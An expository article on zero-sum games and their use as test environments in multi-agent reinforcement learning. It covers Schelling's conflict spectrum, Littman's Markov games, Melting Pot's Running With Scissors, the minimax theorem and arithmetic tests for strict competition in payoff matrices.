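# Zero-sum games as test environments for multi-agent reinforcement learning

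## What is a zero-sum game, and how does it become a test for learning agents?

In a zero-sum game, the players' payoffs add to zero in every outcome, so whatever one side wins, the others lose. Chess is zero-sum if a win counts +1, a loss −1 and a draw 0. Poker among friends is also zero-sum, because the money one player wins comes from the others. The term comes from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. Artificial intelligence researchers adopted these games early as test environments for programs that learn by trial and error, and several of the field's best-known successes were in backgammon, chess, Go and poker.

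In a two-player zero-sum game, one player's gain is the other's loss, so the two cannot both gain by cooperating. The game therefore tests competitive skill without cooperation complicating the results, but it is doubtful as a test of how well agents cooperate.

### Holmes, Moriarty and a payoff matrix

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980, first published in 1960), the economist Thomas Schelling borrowed a scene from the Sherlock Holmes stories. Holmes and his enemy Moriarty are on separate trains, unable to reach each other, and each has to decide whether to get off at the next station or ride on. In the zero-sum version, Holmes wins a prize if they get off at different stations, and Moriarty wins it if they get off at the same one. If winning the prize counts as +1 and missing it as −1, the game fits in a small table, with Holmes's payoff first in each cell.

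| | Moriarty gets off | Moriarty rides on |
|---|---|---|
| Holmes gets off | −1, +1 | +1, −1 |
| Holmes rides on | +1, −1 | −1, +1 |

Holmes and Moriarty are the players, getting off and riding on are their actions, and the table is the payoff matrix. It combines two tables, A with the payoffs of the row player (Holmes) and B with those of the column player (Moriarty). Because the game is zero-sum, every number in B is the matching number in A with its sign reversed, so A alone is enough to describe the game.

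Whatever definite choices the two men make, one of them will wish he had chosen differently. If both get off, Holmes wishes he had ridden on. If Holmes rides on and Moriarty gets off, Moriarty wishes he had ridden on too. Each man can instead use a mixed strategy, which means choosing an action at random with fixed probabilities. Suppose Holmes gets off with probability 0.7. If Moriarty knows this, he will get off every time. He catches Holmes in 70% of cases and misses him in 30%, for an average payoff of 0.7 − 0.3 = +0.4, and Holmes averages −0.4. If Holmes tosses a fair coin instead, Moriarty averages zero whatever he does.

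When both players toss fair coins, neither can improve his average payoff by changing only his own strategy. Game theorists call such a set of strategies a Nash equilibrium, after the mathematician John Nash. He proved that every game with finitely many players and actions has at least one if players may randomize.

An outcome is Pareto-optimal when no other outcome is better for one player and no worse for the rest. All four cells of the table are Pareto-optimal, since moving from one to another either changes neither man's payoff or helps one man at the other's expense. With different payoffs for the same train choices, some outcomes can fail to be Pareto-optimal.

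### From pure conflict to pure common interest

Schelling's second version rewards both men if they get off at the same station, whichever it is. Each gets 1 for meeting and 0 for missing. The two cells where they miss each other are now not Pareto-optimal, because both players would prefer either of the two cells where they meet. This is a common-interest game, meaning that all players receive the same payoff in every outcome. It is not trivial, because the two still cannot talk and may well guess differently.

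In the last version, Holmes and Moriarty both need to meet, but each prefers a different station. Suppose Holmes gets 3 and Moriarty 2 if they meet at the next station, Holmes gets 2 and Moriarty 3 if they meet further down the line, and both get nothing if they miss each other. Schelling called this a mixed-motive game because each man is both the other's partner and his rival, not because either is unsure what he wants.

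Schelling also showed the three classes on a graph that plots each outcome as a point, with one player's payoff on each axis. In a game of pure conflict the points lie along a line that slopes down, and in a game of pure common interest they lie along one that slopes up. A mixed-motive game has at least one pair of points joined by a downward slope and at least one pair joined by an upward slope. In the last version of the train story, going from (0, 0) to (3, 2) raises both men's payoffs, while going from (3, 2) to (2, 3) lowers Holmes's and raises Moriarty's.

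On this picture the zero-sum game is one end of a range, and Schelling complained that game theorists had treated it as the place to start. Players in pure conflict need secrecy, whereas players with a common interest need to make themselves understood, and a theory that grew up around secrecy had little to offer on strikes, negotiations or threats of war. In its background paper on the 2005 economics award, which Schelling shared with Robert Aumann, the Nobel Prize (2018) committee credited him with the point that almost all decisions involving several people mix conflicting and common interests. The range has since passed into machine learning. Du, Leibo and colleagues (2023), in *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning*, sort multi-agent systems into cooperative, competitive and mixed-motive ones and trace the scheme to Schelling. (Many papers also speak of "general-sum" games,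 which simply means that the payoffs obey no restriction.)

Few games lie at the zero-sum end of the range. Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020), in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, cite a catalogue of the 144 games that two players with two actions each can face, distinguished only by how each player ranks the four outcomes. The overwhelming majority contain some common interest. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Resolve Alliance Dilemmas in Many-Player Zero-Sum Games*, generated 1,000 two-by-two games with every payoff drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1, and measured how much the players' combined payoff varied across outcomes. Games in which it was nearly constant, and which were therefore close to zero-sum, were rarer than one might naively expect. Neither result shows how often people or machines meet pure conflict in practice, because real payoffs are not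 drawn from a uniform distribution. Dafoe and colleagues believe that pure conflict is relatively rare in practice too, but do not present this as a finding.

### Agents that learn

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns from the consequences of what it does. At each step the agent observes the state of its environment and picks an action. The environment then moves to a new state, and the agent receives a reward, which is just a number. Its policy is the rule that takes it from what it observes to a choice of action, and the rule may be random, exactly like a mixed strategy. What training tries to raise is the return, the total reward over an episode, often with later rewards discounted:

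return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the reward now, r₁ is the reward one step later, and the discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a goal worth one point counts as 1 if the agent scores at once and about 0.35 if it scores ten steps later. You can read γ as the chance that the game continues after each move.

This model allows only one learner and treats anyone else as part of the environment, with fixed behavior. In *Markov games as a framework for multi-agent reinforcement learning* (1994), the computer scientist Michael Littman used a model without that restriction. A Markov game consists of a set of states, a set of actions for each agent, a rule that gives the probability of each next state, and a reward function for each agent. At every step all the agents act, and the current state and their combined choices, called the joint action, determine each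 agent's reward and the probabilities for the next state. Each agent tries to maximize its own return.

The agents' reward functions determine where a Markov game falls on Schelling's range. If the rewards always add to zero, the game is zero-sum, and if all the agents share a single reward function, it is a common-interest game. Everything else (the map, the moves, what each agent can see) may stay the same. A Markov game with only one state is a payoff matrix that the players face repeatedly. The game theorist Lloyd Shapley published the model in 1953 under the name of stochastic games, four years before the single-agent version appeared, though Littman had taken it for a generalization of the single-agent theory.

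A second learner makes the task harder because each agent's improvement changes the problem the other faces. A policy that once worked against an opponent may fail after that opponent has learned more. Self-play makes use of this by training an agent against copies or earlier versions of itself, so that it always has an opponent of roughly its own strength and needs no human teacher. In *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*, Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021) name AlphaGo and AlphaZero, which play board games, and AlphaStar, which plays the video game StarCraft II, as products of self-play.

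### Running With Scissors

The Melting Pot in that title is a suite of multi-agent environments, most of it from DeepMind. One of them, Running With Scissors, turns the payoff matrix of rock, paper, scissors into a game played on a map. Agents walk around collecting rock, paper and scissors items, and each can fire a beam. When the beam hits another player, the two play a round of rock, paper, scissors, and the items each has collected determine how it plays.

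Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2022), in *Melting Pot 2.0*, give the exact rules. An agent's inventory is a list of three counts, which begins at one of each. Divide every count by the total, and the result is the agent's mixed strategy. The agent that fires is the row player and its target the column player. The row player's payoffs are:

| | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | −10 | +10 |
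| Paper | +10 | 0 | −10 |
| Scissors | −10 | +10 | 0 |

The column player's table is this table with every sign reversed. Each player receives the average payoff its mixture would earn against the other's, so no actions are drawn at random. If v and w are the row and column players' mixtures, written as columns of numbers, the row player gets vᵀAw and the column player gets −vᵀAw.

Take one encounter. The first agent has picked up three papers, so its inventory is (1, 4, 1) and its mixture is 1/6 rock, 4/6 paper, 1/6 scissors. The second has picked up two rocks: inventory (3, 1, 1), mixture 3/5, 1/5, 1/5. The first agent fires. Against the second agent's mixture,

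- rock earns 0 × 3/5 − 10 × 1/5 + 10 × 1/5 = 0,
- paper earns 10 × 3/5 + 0 × 1/5 − 10 × 1/5 = 4,
- scissors earns −10 × 3/5 + 10 × 1/5 + 0 × 1/5 = −4.

Weighting these by the first agent's own mixture gives 1/6 × 0 + 4/6 × 4 + 1/6 × (−4) = 2, so the first agent's reward is +2 and the second's is −2. If each agent had collected five items of its chosen kind before the encounter, the rewards would have been about +3.9 and −3.9. Collecting more of one kind commits an agent more strongly to that choice and increases how much both agents can win or lose.

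The starting inventory holds one item of each kind, which gives a mixture of one third rock, one third paper and one third scissors. This is the Nash equilibrium strategy, and every opponent earns exactly zero against it, so an agent that never picks up anything neither wins nor loses points. To come out ahead, an agent has to find an opponent that favours one item, notice the preference, and collect the item that beats it.

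Agents can't easily tell what their opponents are carrying. They see their own inventories but not those of others, and in the version that ends after a single encounter, each sees only a five-by-five window of squares. An item missing from its usual place is a clue to what the opponent has collected. Agents can also exploit such inferences to deceive each other. For example, an agent can pretend to go for rock, draw its opponent towards paper, and then collect scissors. The matrix game has only three actions and no map, so agents in this environment must also learn how to move, what to watch for and when to act.

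In a longer two-player version, an episode lasts at least 1,000 steps. Inventories reset to one of each item after every encounter, and trained agents usually have more than 50 encounters per episode. Melting Pot tests trained agents against opponents they have never met, including one that always plays whatever would have beaten the agent's previous choice. Agents that keep choosing the same item lose to this opponent. An agent can win by anticipating the opponent's choice. After playing rock, for example, it can expect paper and play scissors. Repeating this reasoning produces the cycle rock, scissors, paper. An agent that discovers the cycle has adapted to another player, which is a kind of social skill, but one that serves only to take points from that player.

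Melting Pot uses the same setup for other games by changing only the payoff matrix. If both players receive 1 on the diagonal and 0 everywhere else, agents on the same kind of map with the same kind of beam have a purely common interest in collecting the same item. Another of the suite's matrices gives the players 3 and 2 if both choose the first item, 2 and 3 if both choose the second, and nothing otherwise. Holmes and Moriarty would face these payoffs if they needed to meet but each preferred a different station.

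### Why the field began with zero-sum games

Littman's 1994 paper introduced a model for any number of agents with any mixture of interests, but dealt only with two agents whose interests were completely opposed. He acknowledged that this made it "impossible to consider important phenomena such as cooperation" and called it a first step. In *A Retrospective for "Markov games that people play"*, written in 2019, Littman recalled that he had wanted to apply reinforcement learning to "sumo", a video game designed by his mentor David Ackley, and saw that a good player would need some randomness to fool its opponent. He was also interested in the general case, but could not work out anything concrete about it in time for the paper and assumed he would have more to say by the next deadline. The problem was so subtle that, 25 years later, he was still not sure it could be meaningfully solved.

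Littman's test environment was a miniature soccer game on a four-by-five grid. Two players move or stand still, the one with the ball tries to carry it into a goal, and a player who runs into the other loses the ball. As in the train example, an attacker has to be unpredictable, because a clever defender can block any fixed attack forever. Littman trained policies with Q-learning, a standard method that looks for the single best action in each state, and with his own minimax-Q, which looks for the random mixture of actions that does best against the strongest possible opponent. With each method, he trained one policy against a random player and another against a second learner of the same design. He then froze each policy and trained a new challenger to beat it.

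The Q-learning policies did not win a single game against their challengers. The minimax-Q policies won 35% and 37.5%, short of the 50% that a perfect policy would reach in this game. Yet the Q-learner trained against an identical Q-learner had earlier won 99.5% of its games against a random player and 76% against a program that Littman wrote by hand, the best scores of the four policies. Littman found that it had learned, by luck, a defence that was perfect against that particular program. The experiment was small, as he later conceded, but it showed early on that a high score against a few opponents can mean little.

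At about the same time, Gerald Tesauro's TD-Gammon was learning backgammon, another zero-sum game, and it helped launch the first big wave of interest in reinforcement learning. Hughes and colleagues trace the longer history of game-playing research from checkers, chess, Hex and Go, where both players see the whole board, to poker and StarCraft, where some information is hidden. They give three reasons researchers kept working on these games. Performance against a human expert is an unambiguous measure of an algorithm. The size of the game tree, meaning all the ways play can branch, roughly ranks games by difficulty, so it is clear which to attempt next. Finally, a player that has found the equilibrium strategy does not, in principle, have to adapt to its opponent, because the minimax theorem guarantees it a minimum average payoff against anyone.

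Comparison with human experts stops being useful once programs beat all of them, as they have in chess and Go. The guarantee has stayed useful for longer, but Hughes and colleagues also count it as a weakness, because if an agent need not respond to the particular player it faces, a test can fail to measure the ability on which human social life seems to rest. Dafoe and colleagues also give a computational reason for the field's early choice of these games. Computers can efficiently find an equilibrium of a two-player zero-sum matrix game by solving a linear program, a standard type of optimization problem.

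Dafoe and colleagues also tried to measure how far the preference went. They used keywords such as "chess", "social dilemma" and "coalitional" to sort papers on multi-agent problems into conflicting-interest, mixed-motive and common-interest work, then counted the citations between fields. As of 2020, around 10–15% of the multi-agent citations in machine learning and reinforcement learning papers went to work on conflicting interests, compared with 2% in economics and 4% in other multi-agent research. The keywords are a rough proxy, as the researchers said. Even the higher share is a modest part of the total, but it is several times the share in the other fields. Reinforcement learning researchers were already turning to games of common interest when the count was published, including the card game Hanabi and the cooking game Overcooked.

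## Why do zero-sum payoffs leave two agents with no common interest?

Two agents have a common interest when some change would be welcome to both. A two-player zero-sum game contains no such change. The proof is short, and most of the difficulty is in working out what the payoffs measure and in the fact that real conflicts rarely have zero-sum payoffs.

### From reversed signs to opposed preferences

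In a zero-sum game, the column player's payoff u₂ is the negative of the row player's payoff u₁ in every outcome. If the row player prefers outcome a to outcome b, then u₁(a) > u₁(b). Multiplying both sides by −1 reverses the inequality, giving −u₁(a) < −u₁(b), or u₂(a) < u₂(b), so the column player prefers b. If the row player is indifferent between the two, so is the column player.

The reversal also holds for lotteries, meaning random draws among outcomes with known probabilities. The row player's expected payoff from a lottery is a weighted average of u₁, and the column player's is the same weighted average of −u₁. Whichever of two lotteries one player prefers, the other player prefers the alternative. (Both have to reckon with the same probabilities. Two people who disagree about how often a coin lands heads can both expect to profit from one bet.)

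Lotteries matter because two players can rank every definite outcome in opposite orders and still have something to agree on. Suppose Ann and Ben face three outcomes:

| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Ben | 0 | 1 | 3 |

Suppose Ann values outcomes X, Y and Z at 3, 1 and 0, and Ben ranks them in the opposite order. Both can still prefer a fair coin toss between X and Z, worth 1.5 to each of them, to Y, worth 1 to each. If the game were zero-sum, Ben's payoffs would be −3, −1 and 0. The toss would then be worth −1.5 to him, so he would prefer Y while Ann would still prefer the toss. This is why Schelling required the outcomes of a pure conflict to lie on a straight line when plotted, not just on any downward-sloping curve.

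Game theorists call a two-player game strictly competitive when the players rank its outcomes in opposite orders. *Zero Sum Games* (Osborne and Rubinstein, 2001) states this condition for pairs of definite actions. If players can randomize, the condition must also cover random mixtures, or Ann and Ben's game would count as strictly competitive.

Every outcome of a two-player zero-sum game is Pareto-optimal. If outcome a were better than b for one player and no worse for the other, the sum of their payoffs, u₁ + u₂, would be larger at a than at b, but it is zero at both. The same reasoning applies to lotteries over outcomes. Any agreement the players could make, such as taking turns winning, tossing a coin or hiring a referee, only replaces one lottery over the game's outcomes with another, so if one player gains from it, the other loses.

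"Interest" here means only a player's preferences over the outcomes of this one game, as the payoffs encode them. Two friends playing chess have completely opposed interests in the result but shared interests in almost everything around it. Neither has to dislike the other or wish them harm. A player tries to lower the opponent's payoff only because that is the same as raising its own. Hostility does not make a game zero-sum either, since two bitter enemies may both prefer a truce to a fight that would ruin them.

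### The minimax theorem

In a zero-sum game, an opponent trying to maximize its own payoff is also trying to minimize the other player's. It therefore makes sense to plan for the worst case, and the central theorem of the subject concerns the best payoff a player can guarantee.

Suppose the row player has to announce its mixed strategy x, and the column player then picks the reply y that hurts it most. With the payoff matrix A, the most the row player can secure is the maximum over x of the minimum over y of xᵀAy. Now suppose that the column player has to announce first. The row player can do no worse than before, since it now replies with full knowledge of the other's strategy. In 1928 the mathematician John von Neumann proved that it does no better either, provided that each player has finitely many actions and may randomize:

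maxₓ min_y xᵀAy = min_y maxₓ xᵀAy = v

The number v is the value of the game. Raghavan's *Zero-Sum Two-Person Games* gives the theorem in an equivalent form that is easier to check by hand. The row player has a mixed strategy that earns at least v on average against each of the column player's actions, and the column player has a mixed strategy that holds the row player to at most v on average, whichever action the row player takes. These are the players' optimal strategies. Checking single actions is enough because the payoff against a mixture is an average of the payoffs against the actions in it.

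Take rock, paper, scissors with ten points for a win. A player who must announce a definite choice loses 10, and one who hears the opponent's definite choice first wins 10, so without randomizing there is a gap of 20 points between the two positions. Let the row player choose rock, paper and scissors with probabilities r, p and s. Its average payoffs are:

- against rock, 10(p − s),
- against paper, 10(s − r),
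- against scissors, 10(r − p).

These three numbers add to zero, so at least one is negative unless all of them are zero, which happens only if r = p = s = 1/3. The even mixture, which agents in Running With Scissors start with, is therefore the only one that no reply can beat. For example, a player who chooses rock half the time and the other two a quarter of the time each loses 2.5 points a round on average to an opponent who always plays paper. The column player can also hold the row player to zero by playing the even mixture, so the value of the game is 0. Raghavan proves that the value is zero whenever the two players could swap roles without changing the game.

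The value of a zero-sum game need not be zero. Raghavan gives the example of a guessing game in which one player picks a card numbered 1, 2 or 3 and the other tries to guess it. The guesser learns after each wrong guess whether it was too high or too low, and pays the picker one unit per guess. The picker's best plan is to choose 1 and 3 with probability 2/5 each and 2 with probability 1/5. The guesser should start with 2 three times in five, and otherwise start with 1 or 3 at random and, if that is wrong, try the other of the two next. The guesser then pays 1.8 units on average, and neither player can guarantee a better result. The game favours the picker, but the players' interests are just as opposed as in rock, paper, scissors.

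The theorem also implies that every Nash equilibrium gives the row player a payoff of exactly v, and that both players' strategies are optimal. In an equilibrium, the column player's strategy is a best reply, so it minimizes the row player's payoff against the row player's strategy. That payoff is therefore at most v, the most that the row player can guarantee. Likewise, the row player's strategy maximizes the payoff against the column player's strategy, so the payoff is at least v. Conversely, any pair of optimal strategies, one for each player, is an equilibrium.

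Equilibria are therefore interchangeable. If the row player follows one equilibrium and the column player another, the result is still an equilibrium and the payoff is still v. Each player can plan its own strategy independently (Farina, 2024, *Setting and equilibria*). The players don't need to agree on which equilibrium to play, which removes one of the most common reasons for them to communicate.

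### Signals, messages and commitment

Chicken is a useful contrast, because its players conflict but also share an interest. Two drivers head towards each other, and each can swerve or drive on. Aumann (1987), in *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality*, gives the game these payoffs:

| | Second driver swerves | Second driver drives on |
|---|---|---|
| First driver swerves | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
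| First driver drives on | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

There are three Nash equilibria. In two, one driver swerves and gets 2 while the other drives on and gets 7. In the third, each swerves with probability 2/3 and averages about 4.67. The equilibria have different payoffs and are not interchangeable. If each driver follows the equilibrium it prefers, both drive on and get zero.

A shared random signal can help both drivers. Suppose a mediator picks one of the three outcomes other than the crash, each with probability 1/3, and privately tells each driver its own part. A driver told to drive on knows the other will swerve, and gets 7 by obeying and 6 by swerving. A driver told to swerve knows the other is equally likely to swerve or drive on, so obeying averages (6 + 2)/2 = 4 and disobeying averages (7 + 0)/2 = 3.5. Both drivers therefore do best by obeying, and each averages (6 + 7 + 2)/3 = 5, more than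 the 4.67 they get by randomizing separately.

The same device achieves nothing in a two-player zero-sum game. The row player can always ignore the mediator and play its optimal strategy, so it will follow the advice only if that gives it at least v on average. The column player will follow only if it gets at least −v. The two payoffs add to zero, so both conditions can hold only if the row player gets exactly v and the column player exactly −v. Cai, Candogan and colleagues, in *Zero-sum Polymatrix Games*, prove something stronger. If neither player can gain by ignoring such a signal, the players can throw it away, randomize separately with the same overall frequencies, and still be in a Nash equilibrium. (They also show that some of the other properties above fail in zero-sum games with more than two players.)

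Messages cannot make both agents better off in a zero-sum game either, because the two expected payoffs add to zero both before and after any message. In Chicken, by contrast, if both drivers are about to drive on, one can truthfully say that it will not swerve. If the other believes this and swerves, the speaker's payoff rises from 0 to 7 and the listener's from 0 to 2. In the zero-sum game between Holmes and Moriarty, if Holmes truthfully says which station he will use and Moriarty believes him, Moriarty gains exactly what Holmes loses. A competent listener can ignore the message, since its optimal strategy protects it whatever the speaker says, so a competent speaker has nothing to gain by talking.

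Commitment also works differently in the two games. A driver who visibly locks the steering wheel wins 7 in Chicken, because the other driver then does better to swerve for 2 than to crash for 0. A player who visibly commits to rock in rock, paper, scissors loses 10. Announcing an optimal mixed strategy neither helps nor hurts. Holmes can tell Moriarty that he is about to toss a fair coin, and Moriarty still averages zero. Holmes does have to hide how the coin landed, because an opponent who sees the actual choice before moving is playing a different and much easier game. Schelling observed that, with rational and fully informed players, moving first is never an advantage in a zero-sum game but can be in a mixed-motive game.

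Threats fail in zero-sum games for a related reason. In Schelling's account, a player who makes a threat commits to doing something it would rather not do if the threat fails, such as blowing up the room unless the other person closes the window. This threat works because the explosion would hurt both people. In a zero-sum game, no outcome is worse for both players than another, so neither player can threaten shared damage or promise a shared reward.

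Schelling described a randomized strategy as "dramatically anticommunicative" because it is meant to give nothing away. A player who uses one does not need to know who the opponent is, or even whether there is one. In chess, it does not matter whether the pieces look like bishops or hamburger buns, or whether the players speak the same language. Schelling then imagined a version of chess in which players also score for the pieces they have left at the end, and neither knows exactly which pieces and squares the other values. Both would want to avoid pointless captures and would need to show each other where they meant to stop. The names of the pieces, the picture on the board and the story told beforehand could all help. Schelling concluded that a theorist can work out a zero-sum game alone, by reasoning about one mind at a time, but has to watch people play a mixed-motive game to learn how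 they reach an understanding.

### Money and territory are not utilities

In everyday speech, people call theft, elections and poker zero-sum because something passes from one side to another and the total stays fixed. The derivation above also requires the payoffs to be utilities, numbers that measure how much each player wants each outcome and whose averages measure how much the player wants each lottery over those outcomes. *“Zero Sum” is a misnomer*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that a transfer that is zero-sum in resources is often far from zero-sum in utility.

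Suppose two people have $100 each and play one evenly matched game for all of it. The winner leaves with $200 and the loser with nothing. They could also call the game off and keep their money. The total is $200 in every case, so the game is constant-sum in money. Now suppose both players are risk-averse and the utility of a sum of money is its square root, so the second hundred dollars is worth less to them than the first.

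| Result | Money | Utilities | Total utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| First player wins | $200, $0 | 14.1, 0 | 14.1 |
| Second player wins | $0, $200 | 0, 14.1 | 14.1 |
| They call it off | $100, $100 | 10, 10 | 20 |

Playing has a utility of half of 14.1, or about 7.1, for each of them, and calling the game off has a utility of 10, so both prefer to call it off. Both would also prefer an unequal division of the money to playing, as long as each got more than $50, because $50 for certain has a utility of about 7.1, the same as the gamble. They agree that they should not play but disagree about how to divide the money, which makes this a mixed-motive game.

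The difference shrinks when the stakes are small compared with what the players own. If each had $10,000 and they played for $100, each would pay only about 25 cents to avoid the risk, so treating the game as zero-sum does little harm. It can do a lot of harm in an election, because a fixed number of seats does not mean that every result is equally good for the country. *“Zero Sum” is a misnomer* proposes the term "completely adversarial" for games in which no outcome is an improvement for everyone. Commenters suggested "zero-sum in political power" or "zero-sum in dollars" when only a resource is meant, to avoid misapplying worst-case reasoning.

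Players competing for territory can also have interests in common. To study bargaining, Schelling devised a parlour game in which two players compete for the states on a map of the United States by placing chips on them. Where both have chips on the same state, they remove equal numbers from each side, and every chip still on the board at the end is worth a dollar to its owner. Each state is also worth a certain sum to the player who holds it, but the sums differ between the two players and neither knows the other's. Only one player can hold a given state, but both lose chips if they fight over it, and each may care most about states that the other hardly wants.

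For agents trained by reinforcement learning, the difference between resources and utilities is usually smaller. The standard training objective is the expected return, so an agent's rewards serve as its utilities, and ten points are worth exactly ten times as much as one. The difference grows if a designer trains agents to avoid risk or rewards them for something besides the score.

### Real adversaries

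Even where payoffs are utilities, pure conflict is hard to find outside designed games. Schelling thought it would arise in a war of complete extermination and "otherwise not even in war". He returned to the subject in *The Strategy of Inflicting Costs* (Schelling, 1967), a paper on military spending, where he called it thoughtless to cite war as an example of a zero-sum relationship. Soldiers and civilians die on both sides. Today's enemy may be tomorrow's ally, and the way the sides fight sets precedents for later wars. For a war to be zero-sum, each side would have to welcome the suffering of the other's children exactly as much as the other side deplored it.

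Several ideas in strategy make no sense without a common interest. Deterrence makes sense only if both sides prefer no war to the war that one of them threatens, and surrender only if at some point both would rather stop than fight on. Schelling wrote that both notions are meaningless in a zero-sum context, along with escalation, arms control and most strategies for limited war.

Schelling found that an analyst can treat some contests within a war as zero-sum, such as code-making against code-breaking and search against evasion. Another is the effort to avoid regular habits, such as being unprepared every Sunday morning. In these contests each side mostly works with fixed resources and does not try to influence the other's intentions. An analyst can easily mistake a battle for such a contest by viewing it from headquarters, but the soldiers in it value their own lives. Schelling observed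 that fear had disabled more combatants than weapons had.

Sometimes the two sides set up a zero-sum contest because they share an interest. In the biblical story of David and Goliath, as Schelling retold it, two armies agreed to let a fight between champions decide which of them would become the other's slaves. The champions' interests were opposed, but both armies had a reason to prefer the duel to a bloody battle. (Goliath's side went back on the agreement when it lost.)

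Two players can also have a common interest when they face each other in more than one contest. Schelling noted that two pure conflicts played together leave room for a bargain unless the players value the stakes in the same proportion. Suppose Ann gains or loses 1 in the first contest and 3 in the second, while Ben gains or loses 3 in the first and 1 in the second. Each contest alone is a pure conflict. If they are evenly matched and fight both, each expects zero, but if Ann concedes the first and Ben concedes the second, each gains 2.

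The full payoffs do not add to zero in any of these cases, so the cases limit where the derivation applies but are not counterexamples to it. If the rewards in a designed environment leave out the losses from fighting, the agents have no shared interest in avoiding a fight.

### Feints against imperfect opponents

Messages cannot help both players in a zero-sum game, but they can help one of them if the other reasons badly. Schelling wrote that a player may gain from an opponent's firm belief about how it will play, if the belief is wrong. Crawford's *Lying for Strategic Advantage* (2003) begins with the example of the Allies' feint at Calais before they landed in Normandy on D-Day. His model allows for players whose strategic reasoning is limited. In some of the main cases he studied, fully rational players exploit the limited ones and are never fooled themselves.

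A small version with invented numbers shows how the attacker gains from a feint. The attacker's payoffs are below, and the defender's are the same with the signs reversed.

| | Defender guards Calais | Defender guards Normandy |
|---|---|---|
| Attack Calais | 0 | 2 |
| Attack Normandy | 1 | 0 |

The attacker's optimal strategy is to attack Calais with probability 1/3, and the defender's is to guard Calais with probability 2/3. The value of the game is 2/3. Suppose the attacker can send a message before the attack, and the message does not affect the payoffs. If the attacker announces Calais and the defender believes it, the defender guards Calais, and the attacker lands in Normandy and gets 1 instead of 2/3. A defender who assumes every announcement is a lie does even worse, because the attacker can announce Calais, attack it while the defender guards Normandy, and get 2. The defender can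 be sure of holding the attacker to an average of 2/3 only by ignoring the message and guarding Calais with probability 2/3.

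## How can total opposition be read off a payoff matrix?

In a strictly competitive game, the players' interests are opposed over random mixtures of actions as well as single outcomes. Nobody can compare every mixture with every other, because there are infinitely many, but some arithmetic on the cells of the payoff matrix is enough. With A as the row player's table and B as the column player's, the tests run from the narrowest to the most general:

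- The game is zero-sum if A + B = 0 in every cell.
- It is constant-sum if A + B comes to the same number in every cell.
- It is strictly competitive if B = −kA + m in every cell, for some positive number k and some number m.

A constant-sum game is the case k = 1, and a zero-sum game also has m = 0.

### Adding the two tables

If the two players' payoffs add to zero in every cell of the matrix, they also add to zero on average, whatever mixture of strategies each player chooses. In Running With Scissors, checking nine cells is therefore enough to show that payoffs add to zero on average for every pair of inventories that two agents could bring to an encounter.

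For rock, paper, scissors, Agapiou and colleagues print only the row player's table because the game is symmetric, meaning both players have the same actions and swapping their roles changes nothing. If the row player chooses rock and the column player chooses paper, the column player gets what a row player would get for paper against rock. The column player's matrix B is therefore the transpose of A, written Aᵀ, which turns the rows of A into columns. The zero-sum test becomes A + Aᵀ = 0.

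You can run this test by eye. Each cell on the diagonal from top left to bottom right is added to itself, so it has to be zero. Every other cell has to be the negative of its mirror image across the diagonal. Melting Pot's table passes because the diagonal holds zeros, rock against paper gives −10 and paper against rock +10, and the other two pairs also cancel.

Melting Pot also includes the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player can cooperate or defect. The row player's table has the rows (3, 0) and (5, 1). Two cooperators get 3 each, two defectors get 1 each, and a player who defects against a cooperator gets 5 and leaves the other with nothing. Adding the transpose gives:

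| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 + 3 = 6 | 0 + 5 = 5 |
| Defect | 5 + 0 = 5 | 1 + 1 = 2 |

The sums vary from cell to cell, so the game is neither zero-sum nor constant-sum. The players also agree in part, since both prefer the cell with the sum of 6 to the cell with the sum of 2.

In OpenSpiel, a library of games for reinforcement learning research, the function `utility_sum()` performs the constant-sum test by returning the players' total payoff if it is the same in every outcome. It returns 0 for tic-tac-toe and for Leduc poker, a miniature form of poker. For the Prisoner's Dilemma it returns `None`, because the total varies. But a varying total doesn't prove that the players share any interests, since their payoffs may just be on different scales.

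### Changing a player's scale

Matching pennies shows how this happens. Alice and Bob each say "heads" or "tails", and Alice wins if they match. If the winner gets 1 and the loser 0, the total is always 1, and subtracting ½ from every payoff makes the game zero-sum. *“Zero Sum” is a misnomer* then multiplies Alice's payoffs by 100:

| | Bob: heads | Bob: tails |
|---|---|---|
| Alice: heads | 100, 0 | 0, 1 |
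| Alice: tails | 0, 1 | 100, 0 |

The totals are now 100 and 1, so the game fails the constant-sum test. But Alice still wants to match, and Bob still wants to avoid matching, just as much as before.

Multiplying all of a player's payoffs by a positive number α and adding a number β doesn't change which mixtures the player prefers. The average payoff from each mixture changes from u to αu + β, so a mixture with a higher average than another still has a higher average afterwards. Similarly, a week that is warmer on average than another in Celsius is also warmer in Fahrenheit. The number α must be positive because a negative α would reverse every preference and α = 0 would erase them all.

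Conversely, two sets of payoffs that give a player the same preferences can differ only by such a rescaling, a result by the economist Peter Hammond that Tewolde (2021) reports in *Game Transformations That Preserve Nash Equilibria or Best Response Sets*. Taking square roots, as in the earlier example of gambling for $100, keeps guaranteed sums of money in the same order but changes which gambles a person will accept, so it is not such a rescaling.

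Preferences alone therefore don't determine the size of a payoff, so adding Alice's payoffs to Bob's means little without a reason to put both on one scale. The same is true of agents that learn from rewards. Multiplying one agent's rewards by 100 may require different training settings, but it doesn't change which of two policies has the higher expected return.

The general test allows for these differences of scale. In the rescaled game of matching pennies, B = −0.01A + 1 in every cell, so k = 0.01 and m = 1. Since k is positive, the players' interests are still totally opposed.

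On Schelling's graph, with the row player's payoff on the horizontal axis, a game passes the test if all its outcomes lie on one falling straight line, whose slope is −k. The outcomes of a zero-sum game lie on the line through the origin with slope −1, and those of a constant-sum game lie on a line parallel to it. If the line is horizontal, the column player does not care which outcome occurs. The Prisoner's Dilemma fails the test because its outcomes, (3, 3), (0, 5), (5, 0) and (1, 1), do not all lie on one line.

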